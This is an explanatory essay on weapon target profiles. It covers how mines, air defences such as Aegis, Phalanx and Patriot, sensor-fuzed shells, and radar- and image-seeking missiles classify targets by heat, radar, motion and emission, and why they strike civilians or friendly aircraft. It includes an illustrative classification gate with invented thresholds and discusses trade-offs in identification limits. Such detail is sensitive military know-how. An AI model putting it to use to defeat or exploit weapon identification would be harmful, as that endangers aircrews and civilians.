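# How weapons define targets by sensor signature, and how those definitions fail

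## What a target profile is and what it leaves out

A target profile is the set of sensor and system conditions under which a weapon treats something as a target. Any weapon that picks out its own targets needs one. In a landmine, the profile can be as simple as the stiffness of a spring. In a ship's missile defence, it may combine the strength of a radar return with the object's speed and heading. An object's signature is the pattern of reflected radar, heat, sound, radio emission or motion that it produces in a sensor. A profile describes signatures, which rarely correspond exactly to the enemy tanks, missiles or soldiers that the weapon's users want to hit. Friendly aircraft, airliners, merchant ships, family cars and purpose-built decoys can all produce signatures that match some weapon's profile.

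### Aiming at a place and aiming at a kind of thing

An artillery officer who shells a crossroads at noon chooses a place and a time. The shell needs no description of the target, because it hits whatever is there when it lands. The strike can still go wrong if the officer has bad intelligence or the shell falls short.

*Target profiles*, a 2019 discussion paper by Richard Moyes for the British organisation Article 36, distinguishes weapons that apply force to a "where and when" from weapons that apply force to a "what". Moyes credits the distinction to remarks by Heather Roff at a UN expert meeting in 2016. Landmines, naval mines, missile defences, certain guided missiles and anti-armour munitions with heat sensors all apply force to a "what". Their users set an area and a period, sometimes loosely, and the sensor determines exactly when and where the explosion happens. Armed forces want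 such weapons because they often don't know where a target is or whether it will come at all, and because an incoming missile may leave no time for a person to aim.

Moyes calls the way these weapons work the sensor-analysis-force process. A sensor produces data about the surroundings, and a mechanism or computer compares the data with the profile. If they match, and the weapon's other conditions are met (for example, it is armed and its timer has not run out), the weapon fires. In a pressure mine, the plate is the sensor, the compression of a spring is the only analysis, and the detonation is the force. In a missile defence system, a radar is the sensor, software does the analysis, and a gun or interceptor applies the force. In both, no person evaluates what caused the sensor reading before the weapon fires.

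Some weapons are borderline cases. A shell may carry a sensor that sets off the charge just above the ground, but the shell's ballistic path ensures that the sensor will trigger, so the gunner has still chosen the place. Some missiles home on a signal that a person picked beforehand, such as one radar's emissions. In that case, a person has identified the object, or at least a blip they took for the object, which is a weaker form of identification.

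### Ten kilograms and a hundred and fifty

Moyes's clearest example is the mine. He distinguishes the target profile from the intended target set, which is what the user wants to attack, and asks how much of that set the profile covers.

An anti-personnel mine might detonate under a weight of more than 10 kg. Its users intend it for enemy soldiers, but its target profile also includes civilian adults, all but the smallest children, livestock and every kind of vehicle. An anti-vehicle mine might need 150 kg. Article 36 draws this profile as the smaller of the two because fewer things press that hard, and a soldier on foot will normally walk over the mine unharmed. But a farmer's tractor or a school bus matches the profile as well as an army truck does.

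Even people and vehicles can be hard to tell apart by pressure, despite the large difference in their weights. In 2001 the British charity Landmine Action had sports biomechanics researchers at Loughborough University look into whether ordinary human movement could set off anti-vehicle mines. They found that jumping down from the back of a light goods vehicle could do it, and that a skipping child could easily exceed 150 kg of downward force. A pressure plate responds to force, and a landing body presses much harder than a standing one. A child who weighs 40 kg reaches 150 kg by landing with a little under four times her standing weight. The mine has not malfunctioned when this happens. Its designers wanted it to detect vehicles, but it could only sense pressure, so they defined a vehicle as anything that presses down with more than 150 kg.

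A profile can also leave out things the user wants to hit. A light motorcycle spreads its weight over two wheels and might carry a soldier safely across the same mine. This error, rejecting a real target, is called a miss, while accepting a non-target is called a false alarm. Designers can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. A narrow profile, such as the recorded sound of one particular enemy warship, will match very little else, but it is useless against other ships and may fail on the right one if its sound changes. A crude profile matches nearly all the intended targets, along with many other things.

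How much harm a crude profile does depends on where someone uses it. Moyes gives the example of a weapon that strikes the heat of vehicle engines in general. In a desert that holds only an armoured column, the profile matches only the vehicles the commander intends to strike. On a road with mixed traffic it also matches civilian cars, and if the weapon strikes only once, each additional car lowers the chance of hitting anything military. Moyes also warns that if engineers test the heat sensor only on armoured vehicles, and then tell commanders that the weapon targets armoured vehicles, they have reported what they tested and left out what else would match. In the podcast episode *Target profiles and labels* (Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi, 2021), he describes a profile as a "bundle of assumptions about the outside world". That seems right, because the assumptions can be good for one week in one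 valley and poor elsewhere, without any change to the weapon.

### Who selects the target

Weapons with target profiles differ in how much a person does once the weapon is active. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) contains the most widely adopted definitions. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An operator-supervised system is an autonomous one designed so that the operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

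Whether a weapon counts as autonomous under the directive depends largely on the word "specific". One particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but tanks in general are not, and neither is one model of tank. So a weapon that searches for anything matching that model's profile is autonomous, however narrow the profile. Academic writers tend to describe a human as "in the loop" or "on the loop". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a commentary from July 2026, "in the loop" roughly corresponds to semi-autonomous and "on the loop" comes closest to operator-supervised.

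These categories depend on how people use a weapon as well as on its hardware. Some missiles switch on their seeker (the sensor in the nose) only after launch and home on what it detects. The Pentagon still counts them as semi-autonomous if the crew follows procedures that make it likely that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. Just Security gives the reverse example of Anduril's Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole attack unaided, though operators have had a person approve each strike. The same commentary raises the case of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. The directive doesn't specify whether a lone tank found nearby still belongs to the group the commander approved.

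A semi-autonomous missile also has a target profile. Even if a person chooses the right ship, the seeker may lock onto the wrong one.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) first published in October 2025, defines autonomous weapons much as the Pentagon does and includes the term "generalized target profile" in its definition. The ICRC regards mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon excludes them from its directive. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent, and almost always with an operator watching who can intervene. It names mines as the exception and expects the restraints on other autonomous weapons to loosen.

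The American definitions above come from the directive's January 2023 text and may change soon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that.

### Identification friend or foe

A radar return shows that something is in the air, roughly where it is and how fast it moves, but not whose it is. To find that out, air forces use identification friend or foe, or IFF. A ground station, ship or aircraft transmits a coded radio pulse, and a transponder on the other aircraft automatically sends back a coded answer. The defender's computer then attaches the answer to the aircraft's track, which is the running record of its position and motion, and the operator sees a friendly symbol on the screen.

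Modern military versions encrypt both the challenge and the reply, so a valid encrypted answer is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly. An enemy aircraft will not answer, but a friendly one may also stay silent because its transponder is broken, its crew loaded yesterday's code or switched the set off to avoid revealing their position, or its wing is blocking the antenna in a turn. The defender's own equipment may also have failed to send the challenge or lost the reply among others. An airliner's transponder answers air traffic control but cannot answer the encrypted military challenge. Despite its name, the system has no reply that means "foe". How strongly silence suggests an enemy depends on how many friendly and neutral aircraft are nearby and how often they fail to answer.

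### What leaves no trace in the sensor

A sensor reading doesn't show allegiance, since two armies may drive the same model of tank. IFF tries to add that information, but it works only if the other party cooperates, and no similar system exists for most of the other facts that make an object a lawful target. Some objects, such as warships and military radars, are military by nature, and a physical signature helps a great deal in identifying them. The ICRC accepts that a profile built on the sonar signature, shape and course of an enemy submarine type is unlikely to match a merchant ship. Other objects become targets only through their use, purpose or location. A civilian vehicle that an army has borrowed to carry soldiers to the front is a military objective only while it does so, but its engine is just as hot afterwards. Utility trucks used by enemy soldiers look like the ones in which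 civilians flee. Purpose is even harder to detect because it depends on what the enemy plans to do with an object.

The difficulty is worse with people, because their status can change within seconds. In sensor data, a soldier putting down a rifle and raising both hands can resemble one about to shoulder a rifle. Wounded soldiers may lie still, wave, or crawl towards the enemy for help. Even human observers need context to interpret some signals. The ICRC notes that some states read a white flag as surrender and others only as a wish to talk. One proposed remedy is to add profiles of protected things, so that the weapon holds fire near an ambulance. Article 36 replies that those profiles have the same weakness as the others. Many sorts of vehicle serve as ambulances, their markings show up differently in different conditions, and a protected vehicle that fails to match gets no protection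 from the profile. Better sensors would help with the markings, but not much with a truck whose use has just changed.

### Four explanations for a failure

One of these weapons may strike the wrong thing, or fail to strike the right one, for many reasons. The Department of Defense's definition of failure includes human error, malfunctions, coding errors, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", among other causes. Most of these causes fit under four explanations, which the invented examples below illustrate.

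A specification error is a flaw in the target profile itself. Even when the sensors work and conditions are as expected, the profile includes things that are not intended targets or excludes things that are. Suppose engineers want a munition to strike tanks and define a tank as a hot engine in a metal body more than six metres long. On a clear day, with every part working, the munition hits a city bus because the bus fits that definition. The Pentagon's definition of failure, which includes inability "to perform as intended or designed", is hard to apply here because the munition performed as designed but not as intended.

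Distribution shift means that the objects, surroundings or sensor conditions differ from those used to design, train or test the profile. Suppose the engineers tighten their heat profile until it separates tanks from everything else on a northern test range in winter. An army then fires the munition in a desert in August, where sheet-metal roofs at midday are as warm as the engines were on the range. A shed matches the profile, and the munition attacks it.

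In an input fault, the profile is sound but the data it receives is missing, stale or wrong. For example, a coastal battery may have a sensible rule to engage only fast vessels inside a closed military zone. If the link that supplies ship positions freezes, a ferry that left the zone ten minutes ago can still appear inside it, and the battery will apply the rule correctly to the wrong position and select the ferry.

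Operator error covers mistakes by the people who set up, supervise or fire the weapon. For example, an operator types two digits of a map reference in the wrong order, and a drone meant to search an enemy depot searches a market road instead. This explanation deserves more suspicion than the other three because it is the easiest to give after an accident. The Pentagon rightly lists "faulty human-machine interaction" separately from human error, because a screen that accepts a search area over a market without a warning is partly the cause of the result.

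Real cases usually involve more than one kind of failure, and the kinds can be hard to tell apart. A decoy that gives off heat like a tank's exposes a specification error if the designers should have expected decoys. It looks more like distribution shift if nobody had yet built one that good. In the ferry case, if the display showed the age of the data in small grey type, and the operator had thirty seconds to decide and had never seen the link freeze in training, then a stale input, a poor display and a human decision all had to coincide before the battery fired.

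## Design documents: how air defences classify by speed, course and radar return

The coastal battery in the ferry example uses one rule about speed and position. Real air defences use longer rules of the same kind. Public documents describe three American systems in useful detail. Patriot is a land-based missile battery, Aegis is the combat system on the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers, and Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that serves as a ship's last defence against missiles. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) counts all three among the weapons that can select and engage targets under defined conditions.

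### From an echo to a track

A radar sends out pulses and picks up the echoes. The delay gives an object's distance, and the direction of the beam gives its bearing and, on many radars, its height. A single echo is poor evidence, because waves, rain, hills and birds also return echoes, which engineers call clutter. So the computer looks for a run of echoes that one moving object could have produced. It predicts where each known object should be by the next sweep and adds a new echo near that spot to the object's track. An echo that fits nowhere may start a new track.

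According to Bath's *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems* (2020), each track on an American warship holds a position and velocity, a class (aircraft, cruise missile, ballistic missile, clutter or debris), sometimes a more exact type, and an identity such as friend or foe. Ordinary radar measurements provide position and velocity, but type and identity generally take extra sensor effort, so the computer can usually calculate how an object is moving well before it has good evidence of what the object is.

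An object's speed and course are also estimates, because the computer smooths raw measurements that jump about. Heavier smoothing gives a steadier speed and course but responds more slowly when the object turns. Bath puts the engagement decision among the functions that need heavy smoothing, because the computer has to predict where the target will be when the interceptor arrives. The track may therefore show an aircraft's old course for a short time after it begins to turn away.

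The computer then compares the track with "doctrine", the Navy's word for stored rules for responding to sensor data. Some rules specify what further evidence the system needs to identify a track. Others match the track's identity and motion to an action, such as launching a missile. If the track satisfies an engagement rule, the system recommends the engagement to an operator or starts it, depending on the mode. It then picks a weapon, calculates an intercept point and schedules the shot.

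People write the rules in advance because there may be no time to think during an attack. *Integrated Ship Defense* (Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey, 2001) describes a supersonic missile skimming the sea. The ship's radar may detect it only when it comes over the horizon, about 10 nautical miles away. At half a nautical mile per second, it hits the ship 20 seconds later. A manual decision typically takes 15 of those seconds, leaving five for the rest of the response.

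Defenders also want time for more than one shot. Bath gives a simplified formula in which each layer of defence stops a missile with probability *p*, and shots succeed or fail independently. The chance that *L* layers stop all *N* missiles in a raid is then [1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*]^*N*. With *p* at 0.7 and five missiles, one layer stops the whole raid about 17% of the time, and three layers about 87%. Extra layers have to start further out, so crews have a strong reason to classify early, on less evidence.

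### Aegis: rules that the crew sets in advance

The Aegis radar automatically detects and tracks more than 100 objects at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). The core of the system is a computer-based command and decision element. The crew sets its responses in advance with doctrine statements, which work like if-then rules.

Prengaman and colleagues print a specimen from a sister system, the Ship Self-Defense System, which does this job on aircraft carriers and amphibious ships. One of its rules controls the Rolling Airframe Missile, a short-range interceptor. In effect, the system may automatically launch up to two missiles if the radar holds an air track moving at 500 knots or more, with an identity of "unknown" and one invalid reply to an encrypted IFF challenge. The crew can also set limits on altitude and on how close the object's course will bring it to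 the ship, though both are blank in the specimen. The identity threshold matters most, because setting it at "unknown" rather than "hostile" lets the missile launch at something nobody has identified, as long as it is fast enough and fails the challenge. One of the carrier's own jets could meet those conditions if it returned fast with a faulty transponder.

The exact thresholds are selected and approved in advance. Operators then assign the statements to sectors around the ship, so that the rules can be stricter towards a busy coast than towards open sea. During an operation, officers can switch statements, for example from one marked "Normal" to one marked "Sensitive". They watch a shared picture that shows each track's number, position and identity. In semi-automatic operation the system recommends an engagement, and in automatic operation it orders the engagement as soon as a track meets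 the rule.

"Normal" and "Sensitive" stand for track-quality scores. The score is the logarithm of the average number of hours between false tracks. A type of track that is false once every 24 hours starts at 1.38, and each additional point means that false tracks are ten times rarer. New detections raise the score and missed ones lower it. The designers accept one false alert to the operators per day, but they want false automatic gunfire to be much rarer and false automatic missile launches ten times rarer still, though the actual intervals are classified.

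The score measures only whether an object is really there, and a friendly jet in a clear sky produces an excellent track. A ship could therefore meet its goal for false tracks and still fire on friendly aircraft. Prengaman and colleagues treat such attacks as a separate and "very serious" problem, which needs automatic identification technology.

### Phalanx: a gun that runs the whole sequence itself

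Phalanx entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it (Sari, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). The original version was completely autonomous, and the Navy later connected the gun to the Ship Self-Defense System and to some Aegis ships (National Research Council, *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense*, 2001). The mount carries its own radars. It searches, evaluates what it finds, tracks targets, fires, and checks whether the target has been destroyed, without operator input during the engagement.

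Sorting objects by motion begins in the gun's radars. General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems' *PHALANX Close-In Weapon System* (2024) describes the search radar as a moving-target type and the tracking radar as pulse Doppler. A moving-target radar compares the echoes of successive pulses and cancels those that haven't changed, so a cliff largely disappears and an approaching missile remains. A Doppler radar uses the shift in an echo's frequency to measure how fast the object is approaching.

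The specimen doctrine also has a column for Phalanx, which gives an idea of the criteria used when a ship's combat system directs the gun. The target must be an airborne radar track moving at 500 knots or more, and an identity of "unknown" is again enough. But the doctrine does not require invalid IFF replies for Phalanx, and it uses the "Sensitive" setting, so the gun can open fire on less evidence than the missile needs. The criteria are looser because Phalanx deals with whatever has got through the other defences, when the ship has very little time left.

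So the crew makes its main decisions before the engagement, when it chooses the rules and decides whether to leave the gun in automatic. The Block 1B version gives the crew a better view of targets. RTX's *Last line of defense* explains that operators at its control stations can visually track and identify a target before firing. The U.S. Navy credits this version's cameras with extending the gun's use to small fast boats, helicopters and drones. Motion is a weak clue for identifying such targets, since a hostile speedboat can move just like a harmless one.

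### Patriot: flight profile and a missing reply

Patriot engages aircraft as well as missiles, often in airspace full of friendly flights. In 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British jet. The UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), explains that the system identifies hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF response. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists speed, range, altitude and angle of descent among the things Patriot analyses.

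A friendly aircraft whose transponder has failed loses its best protection and is also more likely to be classified as a missile, because the system counts the missing reply as evidence of one.

The classification limits are part of the Patriot computer's program. In 2003 they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the British inquiry judged them far too broad for a war against Iraq, which had far fewer types of weapon. The crew adds its own settings at each new site. According to the U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997), these include the battery's location, the terrain that blocks its radar, surveillance areas, priorities, engagement doctrines and launch zones.

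Once the battery is running, operators can still change a good deal. They can challenge a track with IFF, assign it an identity by hand or drop it. They also set the weapon control status, usually on orders from above:

- Under "weapons hold", the battery fires only in self-defence or on a formal order.
- Under "weapons tight", it fires only at tracks identified as hostile.
- Under "weapons free", it may fire at anything not positively identified as friendly.

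The last of these reverses the burden of proof, much as the Navy's specimen does for fast objects.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two engagement modes for Patriot. In semi-automatic mode nothing launches until an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Identification has separate automatic and manual modes, according to an older U.S. Army manual, so a crew could label tracks by hand and still leave the firing to the computer. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, recalls that the Army at first told crews not to use automatic engagement. But ballistic missiles leave too little time for a person to control each step, so by 1997 the Army manual advised crews to fight them in automatic mode.

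On the 1997 console, the operator sees symbols for friendly, unknown and hostile aircraft, and can call up a track's altitude, threat level and flight path. Three buttons stop an engagement. "Engage hold" blocks automatic launches at one track, "cease fire" stops further launches but leaves missiles already in the air, and "hold fire" also destroys those missiles. Hawley complains that automatic mode gives operators few points at which to steer the computer's reasoning. They can stop an engagement, but a symbol and a few numbers may not help them much in understanding why the computer classified a track as a missile.

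COTS Journal's *Patriot™ air and missile defense system upgrading to gamer-style interface* reports that Raytheon, the manufacturer, has since developed an interface with 3-D visuals to replace the old pixelated shapes. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, lists better combat identification and a newer IFF mode among the aims of a software and hardware upgrade that the Army was testing in 2017.

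### A gate with invented numbers

The real limits are secret, so the limits and flights below are invented to show how such a filter, or gate, behaves. Suppose a battery beside an air base uses a gate to identify anti-radiation missiles diving on its radar. The gate accepts any track that is faster than 400 knots (about 740 km/h), below 30,000 feet, descending at 3 degrees or more, heading within 10 degrees of a straight line to the battery, and not answering military IFF challenges.

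| Track | Speed (knots) | Altitude (feet) | Descent | Off the line to the battery | Military IFF reply | In the gate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-radiation missile in a dive | 1,200 | 20,000 | 25° | 2° | None | Yes |
| Friendly jet returning to base, IFF broken | 450 | 18,000 | 4° | 5° | None | Yes |
| Friendly jet returning to base, IFF working | 450 | 18,000 | 4° | 5° | Valid | No |
| Airliner starting its descent to a city beyond the base | 430 | 28,000 | 3° | 8° | None | Yes |
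| Airliner cruising overhead | 470 | 36,000 | 0° | 4° | None | No |
| Light aircraft coming in to land | 90 | 1,500 | 3° | 3° | None | No |
| Cruise missile at low level | 480 | 300 | 0° | 1° | None | No |

The gate catches the diving missile along with two ordinary flights, a friendly jet and an airliner. The friendly jet is included partly because of an input fault, a missing reply that should have arrived. The airliner's inclusion is a specification error, because nothing is wrong with the airliner. It is descending at a normal angle, it is still fast because it is still high, and it never carried an encrypted military transponder. Within a few minutes it will slow down and leave the gate.

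Raising the minimum descent angle from 3 degrees to 10 would exclude both aircraft and still include the diving missile. It would also delay the classification of a missile that glides down at 5 degrees from 40 km away and steepens past 10 degrees only for the last 15 km. At 1,200 knots, or about 617 metres per second, the battery would have about 24 seconds to respond to that missile, compared with about 65 under the old limit. A missile that comes in at 6 degrees all the way would never enter the new gate.

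A minimum speed of 600 knots would also exclude both aircraft, but it would exclude every slower missile too. A narrower heading limit would be of limited help because the battery is beside the base, so pilots returning to the runway also fly towards the battery. Loosening a limit lets in more harmless objects, as North American air defenders found in 2023 when they adjusted their radar filters to catch slow balloons.

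### Why designers rely on motion anyway

Radar can determine an object's speed and course early, from a few position measurements, at long range, at night and through cloud, without the object's cooperation. Speed and course also help identify a threat, because a missile has to approach its target to hit it, and a designer can't easily disguise that. If a ship could be hit within 20 seconds, its crew can treat an object closing at three times the speed of sound as a missile.

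Motion is much less informative at the speeds and heights that aircraft share with missiles. It can't show whether an aircraft carries people, or whether a pilot descending towards an air base intends to bomb it or land there. A closer object usually provides more evidence but leaves less time to use it. Hawley calls Patriot's early engagement logic "brittle" because it couldn't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases, leaving operators to resolve them if they had the time and expertise.

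One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that they had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s anti-ballistic missile system. Safeguard was built to fight incoming nuclear warheads at the edge of space, in a war in which its users would accept enormous risks. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly jets and airliners, where Hawley thinks mistakes in classifying and identifying tracks are considerably more likely. This change of surroundings was a distribution shift that existed before the first Patriot battery entered service.

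## Design documents: how munitions, mines and drones recognise targets

Air defences can rely on speed and course because few harmless objects fly towards a ship at several hundred knots. A parked tank is stationary and stands among lorries, barns and boulders. Weapons that attack objects on the ground or at sea therefore depend on other signatures, such as heat, shape, radio emissions or sound. Manufacturers publish some of the targets these weapons are meant to hit, but very little about the rules for recognising them.

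### The recognition sequence

Automatic target recognition is software that detects objects in sensor data and assigns them to target classes. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the standard three-stage design to Lincoln Laboratory, an American research centre, which proposed it in 1993 for synthetic aperture radar (SAR). This type of radar builds a detailed picture of the ground from a moving aircraft or satellite.

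Prescreening quickly scans a large scene and discards everything that obviously contains no target. A common method compares each point with its surroundings and keeps the points that are brighter by a set margin. In a picture of a valley, that might leave a few hundred bright spots, including vehicles, rocks and metal roofs. Discrimination then tries to remove the natural clutter, for example by checking whether each spot is roughly the size of a vehicle. Classification measures finer features, such as the outline or the pattern of the strongest reflections, and assigns the object to a category or an exact model. Zhou and colleagues give the example of telling a Boeing 737 from an Airbus A330.

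Any stage can permanently reject a real target. If a tank under a net is no brighter than the hillside, prescreening drops it and the classifier never receives it. False alarms depend more on classification, the last stage. A civilian lorry should pass discrimination because it is a vehicle rather than a rock, so only classification can keep it off the target list. Simple weapons such as pressure mines have little or no classification.

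### Heat and shape: SMArt 155 and BONUS

The German SMArt 155 and the Swedish-French BONUS are artillery shells that each release two submunitions over an area the gunners have chosen. Each submunition spins as it falls and scans the ground. If its sensors detect a vehicle, it fires a metal slug down through the thin roof armour.

BAE Systems' *155mm BONUS* (2017) gives enough figures to reconstruct how the submunition searches for a target. It falls at 45 metres per second and spins 15 times per second, with its sensor tilted 30 degrees from the spin axis. If that axis points straight down, the sensor sweeps a circle on the ground whose radius is the height times tan 30°, or about 0.58 times the height. To cover the advertised circle, 200 metres across, the search has to begin about 173 metres up. The submunition drops 3 metres per turn, so each circle's radius is about 1.7 metres smaller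 than the last, and the sensor should cross a vehicle 3 metres wide at least once. The search lasts less than four seconds, during which nobody controls what the weapon strikes inside an area about the size of four football pitches. The submunition destroys itself if it detects no target.

BONUS processes infrared signals at several wavelengths, then combines the result with the object's profile, measured by a laser sensor. Defense Update's *BONUS Artillery Launched Precision Guided Munitions* dates the laser sensor to the second version of the round. The laser can help rule out sun-warmed tarmac, which is hot but flat, while the infrared sensor can help rule out a cold shed, which has height but no engine.

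The SMArt submunition detects targets using infrared and millimetre waves (very short radio waves). METIS's *SMArt-155*, an entry in a munitions database, lists a small radar and a radiometer, which measures natural radiation without transmitting. Bare metal reflects the cold sky, so a vehicle can show up on a radiometer as a cold patch on warmer ground. According to Defense Update's *SMArt Sensor-Fuzed Amunition for 155mm guns*, the submunition fires only when both the infrared and millimetre-wave sensors indicate a target. This reduces false alarms but increases misses, since a tank that has stood all night with its engine off may be too cool for the infrared sensor to detect.

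Published descriptions of the target class vary in breadth, even for the same round. For BONUS, BAE Systems lists armoured personnel carriers, self-propelled guns, infantry fighting vehicles and main battle tanks, but also claims that the round can fight "any armored vehicle". General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems' *SMArt 155* (2017) mentions medium and heavy armour in one place and "any kind of combat vehicles" in another. Shephard Media's *Australian Army tests SMArt 155 projectile* describes the round more narrowly, as meant to destroy heavy armoured fighting vehicles such as main battle tanks. These phrases describe the intended targets, or sometimes only what the warhead can pierce. The target profile itself consists of temperatures, dimensions and reflections, and the manufacturers give no limits for any of them.

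Article 36 used these two rounds as its examples in a 2013 briefing, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*, and warned that a tractor, lorry or school bus might match the target's heat signature. The second sensor weakens that objection but does not remove it. A bus is also a large, warm metal object that stands above the road, so whether the weapon rejects it depends on how tightly the designers set the limits on shape.

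### Radar return: Brimstone and Longbow Hellfire

Brimstone, a British anti-armour missile, entered service in 2005. Its radar seeker works at 94 gigahertz, a wavelength of about 3 millimetres, which lets a small antenna produce a fairly detailed image. Recognition software in the missile then evaluates the image, according to CSIS's profile of the weapon.

*The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* (Mulholland, 2006), a briefing by the squadron leader responsible for weapons in one RAF unit, gives an early list of target classes: armoured personnel carriers, air defence units, self-propelled guns and main battle tanks. In the missile's autonomous mode, the crew enters a target position, the points where the search starts and stops, a self-destruct point and an attack pattern, rather than choosing individual vehicles. Against a column, each missile in a salvo takes a different vehicle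 according to that vehicle's place in the line. The crew therefore sets fairly tight limits on where and when the missile attacks, but leaves the seeker's software to determine what it attacks.

Mulholland also mentions plans for new seeker software to cover sea targets, man-made structures and urban surroundings. By 2023 the advertised list of targets had grown considerably. The manufacturer MBDA's data sheet, *BRIMSTONE* (2023), lists armoured cars, bunkers, fast-moving vehicles and swarms of small attack boats. The list covers all three of the missile's current modes, including targets that only a person has recognised, so a bunker's inclusion doesn't mean the radar can recognise one. In the first mode, the missile follows a laser spot that someone holds on the target. MBDA recommends this mode for static targets with little radar return. The second mode combines laser and radar against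 fast vehicles in cluttered surroundings. Only the third, "fire-and-forget", works without the laser.

The radar-guided Hellfire is an American missile for the Apache helicopter. Before launch, a radar above the helicopter's rotor detects objects, classifies them and ranks them by priority. The U.S. Army's *AH-64 Apache*, a plan for introducing the system, describes how the gunner can then point an optical sight at the top-ranked object to identify it positively. The missile can lock on before launch if the target is moving, or is stationary and nearby. Against distant stationary targets, it locks on shortly after launch, so its own small radar has to find the object again using the position it received.

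The most specific account of the target classes comes from a weak source, the website Military Machine, which lists tracked vehicles, wheeled vehicles, air defence systems and helicopters. If that is right, most of the classes are very broad, since tracked vehicles include bulldozers and wheeled vehicles include buses. Lockheed Martin's *Longbow* (2007) credits the system with reducing fratricide by sharing target coordinates with other sensors so that someone can confirm the target. The claim is sensible, but the benefit depends on the crew having the time and visibility to look.

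### Radio emission: Harpy and anti-radiation missiles

A receiver can detect a military radar by its transmissions. Different types of radar use different frequencies and send different numbers of pulses per second, so the receiver can often tell them apart. The seeker on the American HARM, an anti-radiation missile that entered service in 1983, recognises the pulse rates of particular threat radars, according to the website Air Power Australia. If two radars share a frequency but one sends 1,000 pulses per second and the other 3,000, a seeker set to find the second can ignore the first.

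Changing the target profile of an early HARM meant changing its hardware. The *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* explains that technicians had to tune the seeker to likely threats at a depot, and that every base or ship kept a stock of differently tuned seeker heads. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AGM-88 HARM* notes that a later version has reprogrammable memory, so units can change the profile in the field. A new enemy radar still requires new data, and someone must first have recorded that radar's signals.

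An anti-radiation missile is vulnerable to the enemy switching the radar off. A HARM fired at a known site destroys itself if the radar shuts down before the missile has locked on. The newer AARGM homes on the emissions first, then turns on a millimetre-wave radar to detect the air defence unit's vehicles. It thus has two target profiles, one for a transmission and one for a radar return, and the second can match things that have never transmitted. DOT&E's *AGM-88E Advanced Anti-Radiation Guided Missile (AARGM) Program* (2016) describes how planners can load zones where the missile may strike and zones it must avoid, in an effort to reduce fratricide. The zones supply information about ownership that the radio signal lacks.

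Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) combined this kind of seeker with a drone in its Harpy, a loitering munition that can circle over an area until a target appears and then dive on it. IAI's *HARPY* (2025) calls the weapon "fully autonomous" and says it searches for, identifies and attacks enemy radars. IAI also says on its website that users can launch it without knowing where the target is. Harpy therefore depends on its target profile more than a HARM fired at a known site does, because no one has picked a particular radar for it to attack.

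IAI doesn't publish a list of the radar types that Harpy accepts. A signal doesn't show who owns the radar, so the "enemy radar targets" in IAI's brochure must be whichever types the user selects. Civilian airports and merchant ships also operate radars. A well-chosen list of emissions should exclude most of them, but an outsider can't tell from that phrase how narrow the list is.

The smaller Mini Harpy adds a daylight and infrared camera, so it can also attack objects that emit no radar signals. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) advertises a "man in the loop" to avoid collateral damage, but the company's website offers fully autonomous operation as an option.

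### Ship images: the Naval Strike Missile

The Norwegian company Kongsberg makes the Naval Strike Missile. Its seeker forms an infrared image, which its software compares with stored information about classes of ship. The missile transmits no radar signal while doing this, so the target gets less warning.

A frigate looks long from the side and narrow from the bow, so the image library needs views of each ship from many angles, or a model that covers them. The software has to separate the ship from the sea, estimate its angle and size, and then compare features such as the outline and the positions of the funnel and masts. The outline is more reliable than the hot areas, which change with the sun and with which engines are running. Kongsberg keeps secret which ship classes are stored and how close a match has to be.

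An image contains much more information about a target than a plain radar return does. An older anti-ship missile that homes on any large echo in its search area can select a container ship as readily as a cruiser, and some have hit merchant ships. Matching against an image library easily separates those two. It is less able to distinguish a naval supply ship built to a commercial design from a merchant ship, or to tell apart frigates of the same design bought by two navies.

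Markoff (2014) described a 2013 American test in *Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill*. A bomber launched an experimental missile off southern California, and halfway through the flight the missile cut contact with its operators. It then selected one of three ships, a 260-foot unmanned freighter, and hit it. The test demonstrated that a missile could select a target without a person, but choosing among three ships on a test range is much easier than choosing a target in a busy strait.

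### Sound, vibration and magnetism: mines and torpedoes

Many sea mines react to a ship without touching it. A steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, engines and propellers make noise, and a moving hull lowers the water pressure beneath it. Designers can require two or three of these influences in a set order or within a set number of seconds, so that a minesweeper's noisemaker alone won't set the mine off. They can also add a counter that lets the first few ships pass. The resulting profile describes a moving steel object of roughly a certain size, which may be a ferry or a troopship.

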